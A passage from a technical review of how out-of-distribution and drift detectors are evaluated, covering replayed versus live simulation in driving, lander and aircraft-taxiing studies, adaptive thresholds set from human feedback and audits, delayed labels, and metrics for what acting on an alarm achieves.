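| Runs with a collision, out of 656 | Recorded traffic | Reactive traffic |
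|---|---|---|
| Not the tested car's fault | 195 | 9 |
| The tested car's fault | 113 | 139 |

With recorded traffic, 98% of the vehicle-to-vehicle collisions that were not the tested car's fault were rear-end collisions. Typically, the program drove the tested car more slowly than the human had, and the car behind kept its recorded speed and ran into it. Hard braking by the tested car preceded only 6% of these collisions, so it was not the main cause.

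*AETHER* also says in its abstract that recorded traffic hides some of the collisions that the tested car causes. The evidence for this is weak. The share of runs with such a collision was four percentage points higher under reactive traffic, but the 95% confidence interval runs from two points lower to ten points higher. Reactive traffic also included extra vehicles wherever the road around the car emptied, and adding them could have caused some collisions.

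The four programs ranked in the same order with recorded and reactive traffic, although the differences between adjacent programs were too small to be reliable. Recorded traffic was therefore good enough for a rough ranking, but not for estimating how often a car would crash. The lower crash rate measured with reactive traffic may also be inaccurate, because Li and colleagues did not check whether that traffic behaves like real drivers.

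*AETHER* did not include an OOD detector, but the problem would affect a detector that slows the car. Each alarm would make the car fall behind its recorded position, and the recorded vehicles behind would drive into it. A tester would then blame the detector for collisions that a real driver would have avoided by braking. Both false and correct alarms would look more dangerous than they are.

The simulated images also get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path, because the cameras never recorded the scene from there. Li and colleagues trust a step only if the car is within two or three metres of that path, depending on the program, and within ten degrees of its direction. Of all the steps, 78% met this standard, as did 64% of the collisions that the tested car caused in reactive traffic.

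They set the distance limit by checking how well a driving program could recognise vehicles and pedestrians. An OOD detector could easily need a tighter limit. A blurred or distorted image is unlike the training data even when the simulated road is normal, so the detector might raise alarms because of flaws in the simulator's images. A tester could check for this by moving the car sideways in normal scenes and measuring how far it goes before the false-alarm rate starts to rise.

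### Nine faults in a simulated lander

Mittag and colleagues tested detectors on a mixture of recorded and live faults. Their benchmark uses a learned controller that lands a simulated spacecraft. At each step, the controller fires one of three engines or none, based on eight numbers that describe the lander's position, speed, tilt and contact with the ground. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights, then made 20 test flights for each of nine faults. A flight lasted up to 500 steps, and the fault always began at step 166.

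Five of the nine faults were edits to finished recordings that added noise to the readings, set some readings to zero, shuffled readings in time, shifted all readings to a new range, or replaced them with readings from several steps earlier. The other four faults took effect during the flight, so the controller had to respond to them. In the first, the engine command stuck. The second magnified every change in the lander's state, the third did so only when the controller called for the main engine, and the fourth increased the magnification gradually over 200 steps.

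The division depends on what editing a recording can represent. A stuck engine changes the lander's path, but editing the engine commands in a recording of a normal flight would leave the recorded path unchanged.

#### Separating the fault from the passage of time

A detector's score can rise during a landing even when nothing goes wrong, because the end of a landing differs from the beginning. Comparing scores before and after a fault is therefore an unreliable way to evaluate the detector.

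Mittag and colleagues measured this effect with a *null baseline*. They took flights without a fault, pretended that one had begun at step 166, and calculated the AUROC as usual. If a detector's scores didn't depend on the stage of the flight, its AUROC would be 0.5. One detector, which measures how quickly similar flights drift apart, reached 0.812. Five others had AUROCs between about 0.64 and 0.68. The remaining two had AUROCs of 0.457 and 0.376 because their scores tended to fall during a normal flight, so comparing scores from before and after a real fault would understate their performance.

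Their solution is a *matched-time* comparison. Each faulty flight is paired with a normal flight from the same starting conditions, and only the scores from step 166 onwards count. If $z^{\text{fault}}$ and $z^{\text{normal}}$ are the scores in the two flights, then

$$\text{AUROC} = P\left(z^{\text{fault}}_s > z^{\text{normal}}_t\right),$$

where $s$ and $t$ are random steps from that part of the flight, and a tie counts as half. Both sets of scores now come from the same stage of a landing. The average AUROC of the detector that had scored 0.812 on nothing fell from 0.901 to 0.539, which is barely better than chance. The best detector fell from 0.935 to 0.874. It predicts the lander's next state from its current state and the engine command, and uses the prediction error as its score.

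The same check would improve many replay studies, even those where the abnormal condition begins partway through a recording. If the condition always begins at about the same point, a detector can score well by responding to elapsed time.

#### Were the live faults harder to detect?

For each fault, the table shows the detector with the highest AUROC and how long it took to raise an alarm. Flights without an alarm count as 334 steps.

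| Fault | How applied | Best AUROC | Mean delay of that detector (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy readings | Edited | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings set to zero | Edited | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Edited | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Readings shifted to a new range | Edited | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Delayed readings | Edited | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Stuck engine command | Live | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| Magnified changes | Live | 0.927 | 297.3 |
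| Magnified only with main engine | Live | 0.636 | 334.0 |
| Gradually magnified changes | Live | 0.869 | 326.1 |

The best AUROC averages 0.94 for the faults edited into recordings and 0.84 for the live ones. No fault appears in both forms, so the two groups differ in what goes wrong as well as in how it was applied. The experiment therefore doesn't show that live faults are harder to detect, or that tests on edited recordings overstate detectors' performance.

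The type of fault seems to matter more. Four of the five edited faults produce readings, or combinations of readings, that a working lander would almost never send, and detectors identify them almost perfectly. The fifth replaces current readings with slightly older ones, each of which is ordinary. The best AUROC on this fault is 0.697, lower than on three of the four live faults.

Detection performance also depends on the size of the fault. When Mittag and colleagues varied the severity of magnified changes, the best detector's AUROC rose from 0.608 at the mildest setting to 0.927 at the setting in the table. That increase is three times the gap between the edited and live averages, so a different choice of severities could have removed or reversed the gap.

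Delayed readings would also be a good test of how edited recordings differ from live flights. In the edited recordings, the controller had up-to-date readings throughout and landed normally, and only the detectors received delayed data. In a live flight, a controller that received delayed readings would fire its engines too late. The lander might swing from side to side or crash, which would probably make the fault easier to detect. The same applies to noise and missing readings, although the detectors have little room to improve on those faults.

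The live faults also cannot show what happens when a detector is part of the control loop, because the detectors scored every flight after it had ended. The live faults test whether detectors can detect a fault together with its consequences. The best detector for the stuck engine measures how unusual the lander's state is. It had no information about the engine and responded to where the lander ended up.

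#### Good rankings with late alarms

The top-ranked detector's long average delay, 271.9 steps, includes flights in which it raised no alarm. When the changes were magnified only with the main engine, it raised no alarm in any of the 20 flights, although its AUROC of 0.636 was the highest of the eight detectors.

When every change was magnified, the first detector had an AUROC of 0.927 and a delay of 297 steps. A second detector, which uses recent averages, trends and similar features, had an AUROC of 0.899 and a delay of 27 steps. The second detector would be more useful for a lander, provided it didn't raise too many false alarms.

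Mittag and colleagues measured the delay from the start of the fault to the first alarm after it, and ignored earlier alarms. The slow detector's threshold was the maximum of its normal scores, while most of the others used a high percentile of theirs. If that were the 99th percentile and the steps were independent, 81% of flights would have a false alarm in the 166 steps before the fault. In use, such an alarm might already have triggered the fallback. Some of the fast detectors may therefore have short published delays partly because their thresholds were loose.

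Other figures from the benchmark also suggest that false alarms would be a problem. To detect 95% of the moments after the engine command stuck, the detector with the best AUROC would have to flag 51% of the matching moments in normal flights. For gradually magnified changes, the figure is 49%, and a threshold that flags about half of normal moments would be useless in practice.

### Labelling inputs by what happens to the aircraft

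Live simulation can also improve the labels in a test on stored data. In *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023) label an image abnormal if the aircraft that captures it will leave the runway, regardless of how unusual the image looks or how large the vision system's error is.

Their aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second in the X-Plane simulator. A neural network estimates from each camera image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it points, and a simple rule turns these estimates into a steering command. To produce the labels, Gupta and colleagues:

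1. Divided the possible positions and headings into a grid of about a million points.
2. Rendered the camera image at each point and recorded the steering command that the controller would give.
3. Calculated from these commands which starting points lead off the runway within eight seconds.
4. Labelled an image abnormal if it came from one of those points.

If $x$ is a starting point, $\xi_x(\tau)$ is where the aircraft would be after $\tau$ seconds and $O$ is the area off the runway, then the failure region is

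$$V = \{x : \xi_x(\tau) \in O \text{ for some } \tau \le 8\}.$$

These labels often differ from labels based on the vision system's error. Suppose the aircraft is two metres to the right of the centre line. If the network estimates four metres, the aircraft steers back more sharply than it needs to, which may do no harm. If the network estimates zero, the error is the same size but the aircraft doesn't correct its position. Gupta and colleagues found some starting points where a large error did no harm and others where small errors led the aircraft off the runway. The needless stops in the taxiing test of Sinha and colleagues also involved large but harmless errors. Changing the error threshold didn't fix the mismatch. Measuring the disagreement among five separately trained networks didn't work well either, because in some places all five confidently gave similar wrong answers.

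Gupta and colleagues trained a detector on 240,000 labelled images from three runways in the morning and at night. They tested it in the late afternoon on the same runways and on two new ones. It recognised 90% to 97% of the images that would lead to failure, depending on the runway and weather. Most of its errors came from the edge of the failure region, where two images can look almost the same even though one aircraft will stay on the runway and the other won't. It also did badly on a runway with yellow lines, which its training images didn't include.

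The detector then became part of the control loop. Each flagged image slowed the aircraft by 0.01 metres per second, and normal control resumed as soon as an image wasn't flagged. In one test case on one runway, the failure region shrank by about 29%, from 25.75% of the possible starting points to 18.24%. These percentages count all starting points equally, however often an aircraft would reach them, so they aren't crash rates.

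Timing may also explain part of the improvement. The complete system processed 25 images a second. Even if the detector flagged every one, the aircraft would need 20 seconds to stop, and after eight seconds it would still be moving at 3 metres per second. If Gupta and colleagues used the same eight-second limit for both regions, some aircraft counted as saved may not have reached the edge yet.

Adding the detector reduced the control rate from 33 to 25 images a second. At taxiing speed the aircraft moves only about five centimetres further between images, so the slower rate probably made little difference, unlike the slow processing that caused collisions on the Duckiebot.

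Such labels apply to only one controller. When Gupta and colleagues trained the vision network further on its own failures, the failure region shrank and some abnormal images became normal. The fallback also shrinks the region, but images from the starting points it makes safe are still labeled "abnormal", even though the monitored aircraft would now stay on the runway. Developers have to repeat the simulation whenever they change the controller and decide whether the labels should describe the aircraft with or without its fallback.

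### One detector, one fault, both tests

Scoring the same detector on the same fault in both replay and live operation would measure the performance gap most clearly. None of these experiments does so, and published examples are hard to find.

Some studies come close to testing the same detector on recorded and live runs. *ReAP* first tests its failure monitor on recorded runs of simulated robots and then deploys it on a real robot. One of the simulated settings uses the same kind of controller as the real robot, but the tasks are different. Any change in the monitor's performance could therefore come from the tasks, the move to a real robot or running live. Wang and colleagues compared crash detectors but did not test any of them both on recorded runs and live.

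Repeating a recorded run exactly can be difficult, even in simulation. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes an attempt to recreate a simulated robot's recorded failure from its saved random seeds. The robot's actions were almost identical for the first four calls to its controller, then diverged by as much as 0.263 per call, compared with a typical action size of 0.12. The second run also failed, but in a different way, so its images couldn't show what had triggered the original alarm. In at least 5% of cases in *AETHER*, repeating a run with the same set-up changed whether a collision occurred. A tester who compares one recording with one live run could mistake this variation for an effect of the detector.

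A sound experiment would therefore save the detector's exact inputs during each live run and replay them. Any difference in scores before the first alarm would then point to a problem with timing or software. The tester could also add the fault from the live runs to recordings of normal runs and compare the detection delays. The controller doesn't react to the fault in these edited recordings, so the comparison would show how much that reaction affects the delay. Repeating the live runs unchanged would show how much the results vary by chance.

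The lander benchmark already has most of what this experiment requires. Its normal live flights reproduce the recorded ones exactly, so random variation wouldn't obscure the result. Mittag and colleagues would only have to delay the readings to the controller as well as to the detectors, and compare the two sets of flights.

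## Detectors that learn from feedback while conditions drift

Mittag and colleagues kept their detectors fixed during the test. An adaptive detector changes its threshold or its scoring as it runs, so its results on the same inputs can depend on their order and on which labels it receives.

Suppose a detector's threshold starts at 5 and rises by 1 whenever a person marks an alarm as false. The test contains one normal frame that scores 6 and one snowy frame that scores 5.5. If the normal frame comes first and a person marks its alarm as false, the threshold rises to 6 and the detector misses the snowy frame. If nobody reviews that alarm, the threshold stays at 5 and the detector catches the snowy frame. The detector also catches the snowy frame if it comes first. The miss rate is 100% in the first case and 0% in the other two.

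A recording of the inputs may not be enough to evaluate a detector that learns from feedback after its first alarm, even if the alarm has no effect on the machine. The alarm may prompt a person to supply a label, which changes how the detector treats later inputs.

### Testing each input before learning from it

The standard way to evaluate a system that learns as it runs is to test it on each input only before it has learned from that input. The detector scores the new input, the tester records whether the result was right, and only then can the detector learn from the input.

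The result is a curve over time, because the detector keeps changing. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) describes two ways to keep the curve up to date. A sliding window counts only the latest results, such as the last 1,000. Exponential fading multiplies the weight of every older result by a factor at each step. With a factor of 0.98, a result loses half its weight after about 34 steps. A shorter window or faster fading makes the curve respond more quickly to change, but also makes it noisier.

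A short memory also causes problems when abnormal inputs are rare. Prati and de Faria used a record of card payments in which 0.17% were fraudulent. Because frauds cluster in time, 38% of windows of 1,000 payments contained none, compared with the 18% expected if frauds had arrived independently. In a window without fraud, the miss rate is zero divided by zero. Some common software replaces this undefined value with a fixed number, which can look like a sudden change in performance.

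An adaptive detector can also learn without human labels. In *Few-shot Online Anomaly Detection and Segmentation*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2024) propose such a detector for factory inspection. It starts from a few normal images, then inspects a stream of unlabelled ones and updates itself with those it classifies as normal. Wei and colleagues note that defective images misclassified as normal can contaminate the model. Accuracy rose as more images arrived, but the two test sets, MVTec AD and BTAD, contain product photographs rather than recordings of a production line, so the order of the images doesn't represent the passage of time. The rise shows that the detector benefits from more data, but not that it can follow drift.

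Shuffling a real recording has the same effect. Suppose a recording contains 5,000 summer images followed by 5,000 winter ones. In the original order, the detector receives its first winter image after learning only from summer. In a shuffled order, about 50 of the first 100 images show winter, so the detector learns about winter almost immediately and never has to adapt to a change. Shuffling also hides the harm that adaptation can do, such as learning to accept a fault that worsens slowly. The fusion predictor of Zhou and colleagues, though not adaptive, also looked better on shuffled discharges than on later ones.

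### Counting the misses nobody looked for

In many systems, people check only the inputs that the detector flags, so the abnormal inputs it accepts are never logged as misses. One remedy is an audit, in which people also label a random fraction $p$ of the accepted inputs.

Suppose people find that 40 flagged inputs are abnormal, and an audit of a random 10% of the accepted inputs finds two more. Each of those two represents about ten abnormal inputs that the detector accepted, so the best estimate is 20 misses among 60 abnormal inputs.

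| Labels used | Calculation | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged inputs only | 0/40 | 0% |
| Flagged and audited inputs, unweighted | 2/42 | 5% |
| Flagged and audited inputs, weighted | 20/60 | 33% |

In general, let $s_u$ be the score of an input $u$ that people have found abnormal. Its weight $Z_u$ is 1 if the detector flagged it and $1/p$ if the audit found it. The estimated miss rate at a threshold $\lambda$ is

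$$\hat m(\lambda) = \frac{\sum_u Z_u\,\mathbf 1\{s_u<\lambda\}}{\sum_u Z_u}.$$

The weights remove the bias but leave a lot of uncertainty. If an audit finds two misses, the 95% confidence interval for the true number of misses runs from about 2 to 72, which corresponds to a miss rate between 6% and 64%.

A log with labels only for flagged inputs can't be used to evaluate a new threshold fairly either. Suppose a developer wants to raise the threshold, and 10 of the 40 abnormal inputs labeled in the log would fall below the new value. The miss rate calculated from the log alone would be 10/40, or 25%. Including the 20 misses estimated from the audit raises it to 30/60, or 50%. If the developer wants to lower the threshold instead, the additional flagged inputs have no labels, so detections can't be distinguished from false alarms. A new detector is also at a disadvantage, because abnormal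 inputs that only it would flag have no labels and can't be counted as detections.

An audited log can be used to score new thresholds if it records each input's probability of being labeled and that probability was never zero. But it can't show exactly how a different adaptive detector would have behaved, because that detector would have requested different labels and learned from them.

### Setting the threshold from human feedback

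Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, build an adaptive detector around such an audit. Their "false positive rate" is the miss rate, and their "true positive rate" is one minus the false-alarm rate. They also give normal inputs the higher scores, which the following description reverses:

1. Start with a threshold so low that the detector flags every input.
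2. Ask a person to label every flagged input and a random fraction $p$ of the accepted ones.
3. Estimate the miss rate at each candidate threshold, giving abnormal inputs found by the audit a weight of $1/p$.
4. Add a safety margin, which shrinks as people find more abnormal inputs.
5. Choose the highest threshold at which the estimate plus the margin stays within the limit, such as 5%. Repeat from step 2 with the next input.

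As printed, the 2024 formula divides by the number of abnormal inputs people have identified, not by the sum of the weights. In the example above it would give 20/42, or 48%, so its error is on the cautious side. A follow-up by Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, uses the sum.

The margin has to be unusually wide because the method recalculates the threshold after every input. An ordinary 95% confidence interval, checked thousands of times, would probably fail at some point. The margin therefore holds for all candidate thresholds and all times at once, with probability $1-\delta$:

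$$\psi = \sqrt{\frac{3c}{N}\left[2\ln\ln\frac{3cN}{2}+\ln\frac{2L}{\delta}\right]}, \qquad c = 1-\beta+\frac{\beta}{p^2}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of abnormal inputs that people have identified, $\beta$ is the share of them that the audit found, and $L$ is the number of candidate thresholds. The $1/p^2$ factor widens the margin when audits are rare.

With 1,000 candidate thresholds and the experiments' $\delta$ of 0.2, this margin would stay above 5% until people had identified about 17,000 abnormal inputs. Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore used a formula of the same form with smaller constants, which they chose by simulating coin tosses. The proof doesn't cover these constants, but they let the detector start accepting inputs much sooner, as the following results from simulated scores show.

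| Share of inputs that are abnormal | Inputs before the detector accepts any | Abnormal inputs among them | Inputs until the miss rate is within one point of the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 354 | 93,011 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 353 | 53,971 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 355 | 50,748 |
| 20% | 1,770 | 354 | 40,240 |

The third column is the product of the first two and barely varies. The detector needs about 350 abnormal examples before it can accept anything, and until then a person has to label every input. If one input in a thousand were abnormal, that would take about 350,000 labels.

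The labelling also continues afterwards. In the main simulated stream, 20% of inputs were abnormal and $p$ was 0.2. The average normal and abnormal scores were 11.5 apart, and both sets of scores had a standard deviation of 4. At the ideal threshold for 5% misses, the detector would flag about 11% of normal inputs, and people would label about 42% of all inputs, counting alarms and audits. That may be realistic for brain scans, which Vishwakarma and colleagues use as their example, but it is hardly realistic for a camera that delivers ten frames a second.

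The method kept the miss rate below 5% on simulated scores and on image data with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, as the normal class. A fixed threshold that accepted 95% of normal inputs far exceeded the limit, and a version of the method without the safety margin also exceeded it.

#### When the abnormal inputs change

The guarantee covers only stationary conditions, in which each input is drawn independently from a fixed mixture. Drift among normal inputs doesn't affect the miss rate at a given threshold, but it can raise the false-alarm rate and so the number of labels people must supply. Drift among abnormal inputs does affect the miss rate.

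Vishwakarma and colleagues tested this by changing the abnormal inputs halfway through the 100,000 inputs. In the simulated stream, the average abnormal score moved one unit closer to the average normal score. At the old ideal threshold, the miss rate would rise from 5% to about 8%. Adjusting the threshold to bring the miss rate back to 5% would raise the false-alarm rate from 11% to about 16%.

Old labels slow the response because they describe abnormal inputs that no longer occur. The researchers therefore estimated the miss rate from only the most recent abnormal inputs. A small window detects the change sooner, but its margin never becomes very narrow, so the detector keeps flagging more normal inputs than necessary. They also tried a cautious restart, which emptied the window and flagged everything again when the estimated miss rate exceeded the limit by more than the margin. A window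 of 10,000 abnormal inputs was a good compromise, while a window of 5,000 detected the change earlier but never got close to the ideal threshold.

### Retraining the score as well

A better threshold can't help much if the score barely separates normal from abnormal inputs. ASAT therefore retrains the score during use. It trains a small neural network on the features of a fixed image classifier, using stored normal images and the abnormal ones that people have identified. In the tests with unchanging abnormal inputs, ASAT retrained the score after every 100 new abnormal images at first and less often later. It adopts a new score only if that score accepts clearly more of the stored normal images than the current one, and it sets the threshold with the 2024 method.

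Yamada and colleagues again used CIFAR-10 as the normal data, with 20% abnormal images and a 20% audit. When conditions did not change, both ASAT and the 2024 method kept the miss rate below 5%. ASAT started more slowly because its margin was wider, but it overtook the 2024 method in every setting. When both began with the same energy-based score, ASAT eventually raised the share of normal images it accepted by over 40%, which reduced needless reviews.

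Yamada and colleagues switched the type of abnormal image after 50,000 inputs. The miss rate stayed within the limit when the new abnormal images were easier to distinguish from normal ones, but exceeded it for a while when they were harder. In one test, ASAT initially exceeded the limit by more than the method with a fixed score did, because ASAT's score had specialised in the earlier abnormal images. ASAT recovered quickly, and it accepted more normal images than the fixed-score method both before and after the switch.

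The published curves probably understate that temporary rise in misses. In the tests with a change, each point averages the previous 50,000 inputs, which Yamada and colleagues describe as a more optimistic choice. If the miss rate jumped from 4% to 20%, the curve would show only 5.6% after 5,000 inputs, because nine tenths of the window would still predate the change.

The proof covers a more cautious version of ASAT than the one tested. In the proof, ASAT estimates the miss rate only from labels collected after it trained the current score. In the experiments, it also reused labels from training, which can make a score look better than it is, and it used a margin with tuned constants. The experiments are therefore evidence that ASAT can work on these image collections, but the formal guarantee doesn't apply to the version tested.

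### What a replayed feedback experiment assumes

Both of these studies replayed feedback. The test data already contained the correct label for every image, and the program revealed a label whenever the method asked for one. This set-up has four assumptions built in:

- labels arrive instantly
- labels are correct
- reviewers can handle any workload without slowing down or making more mistakes
- the inputs that arrive next don't depend on the alarms.

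Yamada and colleagues acknowledge the second assumption and suggest that methods for noisy labels could relax it. They also acknowledge that the guarantee requires unchanging abnormal inputs, and that they haven't tested covariate shifts such as noise or lower resolution. They don't list delay, workload or the effect of alarms on later inputs as limitations. In their conclusion, Vishwakarma and colleagues name only one limitation, the need for stationary conditions.

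Wrong labels matter most in the audit, because the weights multiply them. In the example with 40 flagged abnormal inputs, the estimated miss rate was 33%. It would have fallen to 20% (10/50) if the reviewer had overlooked one of the two audited misses, and risen to 43% (30/70) if the reviewer had wrongly called one normal input abnormal.

The workload is heaviest when conditions have just changed. In the simulated stream, a restart would raise the share of inputs that people must label from about 42% to 100%. Reviewers would have to work more than twice as fast on unfamiliar inputs, which is probably when they are most prone to mistakes.

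The fourth assumption fails for any machine that stops when the detector raises an alarm. Suppose a vehicle meets ten snow flurries, each lasting 100 frames, and the detector flags every frame of nine flurries but none of the tenth. In replay, the detector misses 100 of 1,000 snowy frames, or 10%. In deployment, the vehicle stops at the first flagged frame of each recognised flurry and records nothing more until the snow has passed. It therefore records nine flagged frames and 100 missed ones, a per-frame miss rate of 92%.

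The feedback method would respond to these two figures very differently, although the detector recognises the same nine flurries in both tests. In live use, the method would lower the threshold much further to get the miss rate under 5%, causing many more false alarms. Counting flurries instead of frames gives a miss rate of 10% in both tests. Feedback methods for a machine that acts on its alarms should therefore probably count separate events, but they would then need hundreds of abnormal events rather than hundreds of abnormal frames.

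### Labels that arrive late or never

Prati and de Faria studied delayed and missing labels in classifiers, not OOD detectors. In one of their cases, the reverse of the audit example, a bank that blocks suspicious payments learns whether the payments it accepted were fraudulent, but usually not whether the blocked ones were. Its log therefore contains missed fraud but few confirmed detections. In a simulated stream with a 10% audit of the flagged cases, counting only the available labels overstated the miss rate by about 43 percentage points.

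Delayed labels caused much less error than missing labels. When every label arrived about 25 steps late, the average error in the estimated miss rate was under one percentage point. When some labels were missing, delaying the rest by the same amount left the 43-point error unchanged. But this delay was short compared with the evaluator's window of about 100 steps. A delay longer than the window would leave it with no labels.

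The result also assumes that delay doesn't depend on whether the detector was right. This may not hold when people provide the feedback. A reviewer may confirm an alarm within minutes, while a miss may be discovered only after a complaint or an accident. Recent results would then include most of the detections but few of the misses.

Prati and de Faria compared two corrections. One uses the audit weights. The other temporarily replaces each missing label with the classifier's estimated probability, adjusted to match past outcomes. In the simulated stream without delay, both removed nearly all of the error in the miss rate. Results from the weights varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the probabilities.

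On the card payments, with simulated delays and audits, the weights were more reliable than the probabilities. When the evaluator counted the whole history, the weights kept the average error in the miss rate within half a percentage point. The probabilities did nearly as well without delay, but were off by about 14 points with it. With a fading memory that held the equivalent of only 1.7 frauds, the weights failed too, with an average error of 29 points, because correct weights can't make up for having almost no abnormal examples.

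#### False alarms when the proportions change

A monitor that tracks the error rate can raise an alarm when the classifier is working just as before but the proportion of abnormal inputs has changed. This change is called label shift. For example, a classifier that misses 10% of abnormal inputs and flags 30% of normal ones has an error rate of 20% when half the inputs are abnormal. If the abnormal share falls to 10%, the error rate rises to 28%, although the miss rate and the false-alarm rate stay the same.

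Prati and de Faria measured how often this causes monitors to raise false alarms. For a classifier with these two rates, label shift raised the share of runs with a false alarm by up to 70 percentage points for DDM, a widely used monitor of the error rate. Their own monitor tracks the classifier's miss rate and false-alarm rate separately, and updates each only when an input of the relevant class arrives. Label shift caused no measurable increase in this monitor's false alarms, in either simulated streams or streams they built by resampling four real datasets.

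This monitor needs labels and enough abnormal inputs. It detected an abrupt 20-point rise in the false-alarm rate in 86% of simulated runs. It detected a 20-point rise in the miss rate in only 19% of runs when about 25 abnormal inputs followed the change, but in 85% when about 250 did.

The monitor also depended heavily on the order of the data. Prati and de Faria set its threshold on shuffled data so that it would raise a false alarm in 5% of runs without a change. When they then ran it on electricity-market and airline records in their original order, without adding any change, it raised alarms in 68% to 99% of runs.

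Part of the reason is the correlation between neighbouring results. Correcting for this using long stretches of data lowered the share of runs with an alarm to 22–25% for the electricity data and 45–51% for the airline data. The correction also made the monitor worse at detecting an added fault. In the electricity data, it detected the fault in 9–29% of runs, down from over 90%. The researchers attribute the remaining alarms to real drift in the records, which shuffling the data had hidden, so some of the "false" alarms were responses to real changes.

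### From alarm to recovery

Detecting drift doesn't restore performance. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes Drift2Act, a program that monitors a classifier and chooses how to respond to drift. It can adjust the classifier's confidence, adapt the model to recent inputs, request labels, retrain, return to an earlier version or hand inputs to a person. It bases the choice on its estimate of the most likely type of drift, the cost of each response and an upper bound on the current error rate.

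The bound comes from labels for $n$ random inputs in a recent window. If $\hat R$ is the error rate among them, then the bound at step $t$ is

$$U_t = \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{\pi^2n^2}{6\delta_t}}, \qquad \delta_t=\frac{6\delta}{\pi^2t^2}.$$

If $U_t$ exceeds a limit (20% in the experiments), the program hands inputs to people and schedules either retraining or a return to an earlier version. As in the audit, random sampling matters because labels from flagged inputs alone would give a biased error rate.

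Lamaakal and colleagues measured detection delay and recovery time, which is the time from the start of the drift until the error rate is back within the limit. The table shows their results for tissue images from several hospitals, where switching hospitals caused the drift.

| Method | Detection delay (steps) | Recovery time (steps) | Limit violations | Cost (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms only | 22 | 210 | 46 | 3.2 |
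| Handing over uncertain inputs | 24 | 160 | 14 | 9.8 |
| Continuous adaptation | 18 | 74 | 3 | 58.0 |
| Retraining on a schedule | 35 | 96 | 9 | 41.5 |
| Drift2Act without the bound | 19 | 98 | 7 | 18.7 |
| Drift2Act | 20 | 62 | 0 | 24.6 |

Drift2Act detected the drift only two steps earlier than the system that only raised alarms, but it recovered 148 steps sooner. Results were similar for drawings and photographs in changing styles, where its detection delay was 24 steps instead of 28 and its recovery time was 88 steps instead of 260. Comparing only detection delays would therefore have missed nearly all of the difference between the two systems. The alarm-only system took no corrective action, so its recovery must have come from a change in the stream, such as the planned return to an earlier hospital.

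The exact figures are less convincing. By the printed definitions, every step before recovery is a limit violation, so a recovery time of 62 steps should mean at least 62 violations, but the table lists zero. The costs are also hard to reconcile with the bound. At step 1,000, with an observed error rate of 10% and the paper's $\delta$ of 0.05, the formula requires about 1,600 labels to bring the bound down to 20%. At the stated price of 0.05 units per label, these labels would cost about 80 units, more than three times the reported total. The total may leave out the labels used for the bound.

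Lamaakal and colleagues simulated much of the setting. They joined existing image collections into streams, fixed the label delay at 50 steps, and chose the costs and the waiting times between major interventions. Drift2Act's actions changed the classifier but never the images that arrived next. Once Drift2Act starts handing inputs to people, the recovery time counts only errors on the inputs that the classifier still handles, so a system could appear to recover by passing on every difficult case. The published results don't include the share of inputs that Drift2Act kept.

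## Experiments that measure what acting on an alarm achieves

To measure the benefit of a response such as Drift2Act's retraining or a car's braking, a tester needs the outcomes with and without it, but each run produces only one. Some researchers make an assumption about the missing outcome. Others restart a saved simulation to produce it, or randomise the response so that they can estimate it from similar runs.

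### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three metrics for a monitor that checks a perception model. Every input gets two numbers. The safety return $R^S$ adds up how safe the machine is from then on, and the mission return $R^M$ adds up how much of its task it completes. If $f$ is the model, $m$ the monitor and $f^*$ an ideal model that makes no mistakes, then averaging over inputs gives

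$$\mathrm{SG} = \mathbb{E}\big[R^S_{(f,m)} - R^S_f\big], \quad \mathrm{RH} = \mathbb{E}\big[R^S_{f^*} - R^S_{(f,m)}\big], \quad \mathrm{AC} = \mathbb{E}\big[R^M_f - R^M_{(f,m)}\big].$$

The safety gain (SG) is the hazard the monitor removes, the residual hazard (RH) is the hazard that remains, and the availability cost (AC) is the work the machine loses. SG and RH add up to the hazard of the model without a monitor.

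Nobody can compute these returns exactly for a car in traffic, so testers approximate them. The simplest approximation treats each labelled image separately. A wrong answer that the monitor accepts counts as one unit of hazard, and a right answer that it rejects counts as one unit of lost work. Suppose a model is wrong on 20 of 100 images, and the monitor rejects 12 of those 20 and 16 of the other 80. Then SG is 0.12, RH is 0.08 and AC is 0.16.

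The choice of approximation can reverse the evaluation of a monitor. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car encountering a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. The monitor checked the camera image's contrast and the consistency of detections between frames, and triggered an emergency stop when either looked wrong. They ran the scenario 53 times with smoke, sun flare, noise and other image faults, and scored the same monitor in two ways.

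| What the score counts | SG | RH | AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors, frame by frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Scored frame by frame, the monitor removed three quarters of the hazard while losing few frames. In the simulated drives, it prevented only about four of eight accidents, and the car lost 80% of its driving time. The frame-by-frame score counts a false alarm as one lost frame, but in the simulation a false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. The researchers also assumed that the car stops instantly. A real car needs distance to brake, so it would probably avoid fewer accidents, but it could also drive on after a false alarm and lose less time.

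The image-by-image approximation also assumes that rejecting an input is always safe. In another of their tests, a drone in an emergency picks a landing zone from a camera image. The monitor rejects doubtful zones, and if none remains, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when scored zone by zone, but about 34% when scored by where the drone would come down, because rejecting a good zone can leave the drone with no option but the parachute. On some images, the monitor reduced safety.

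### Monitors for a runway detector

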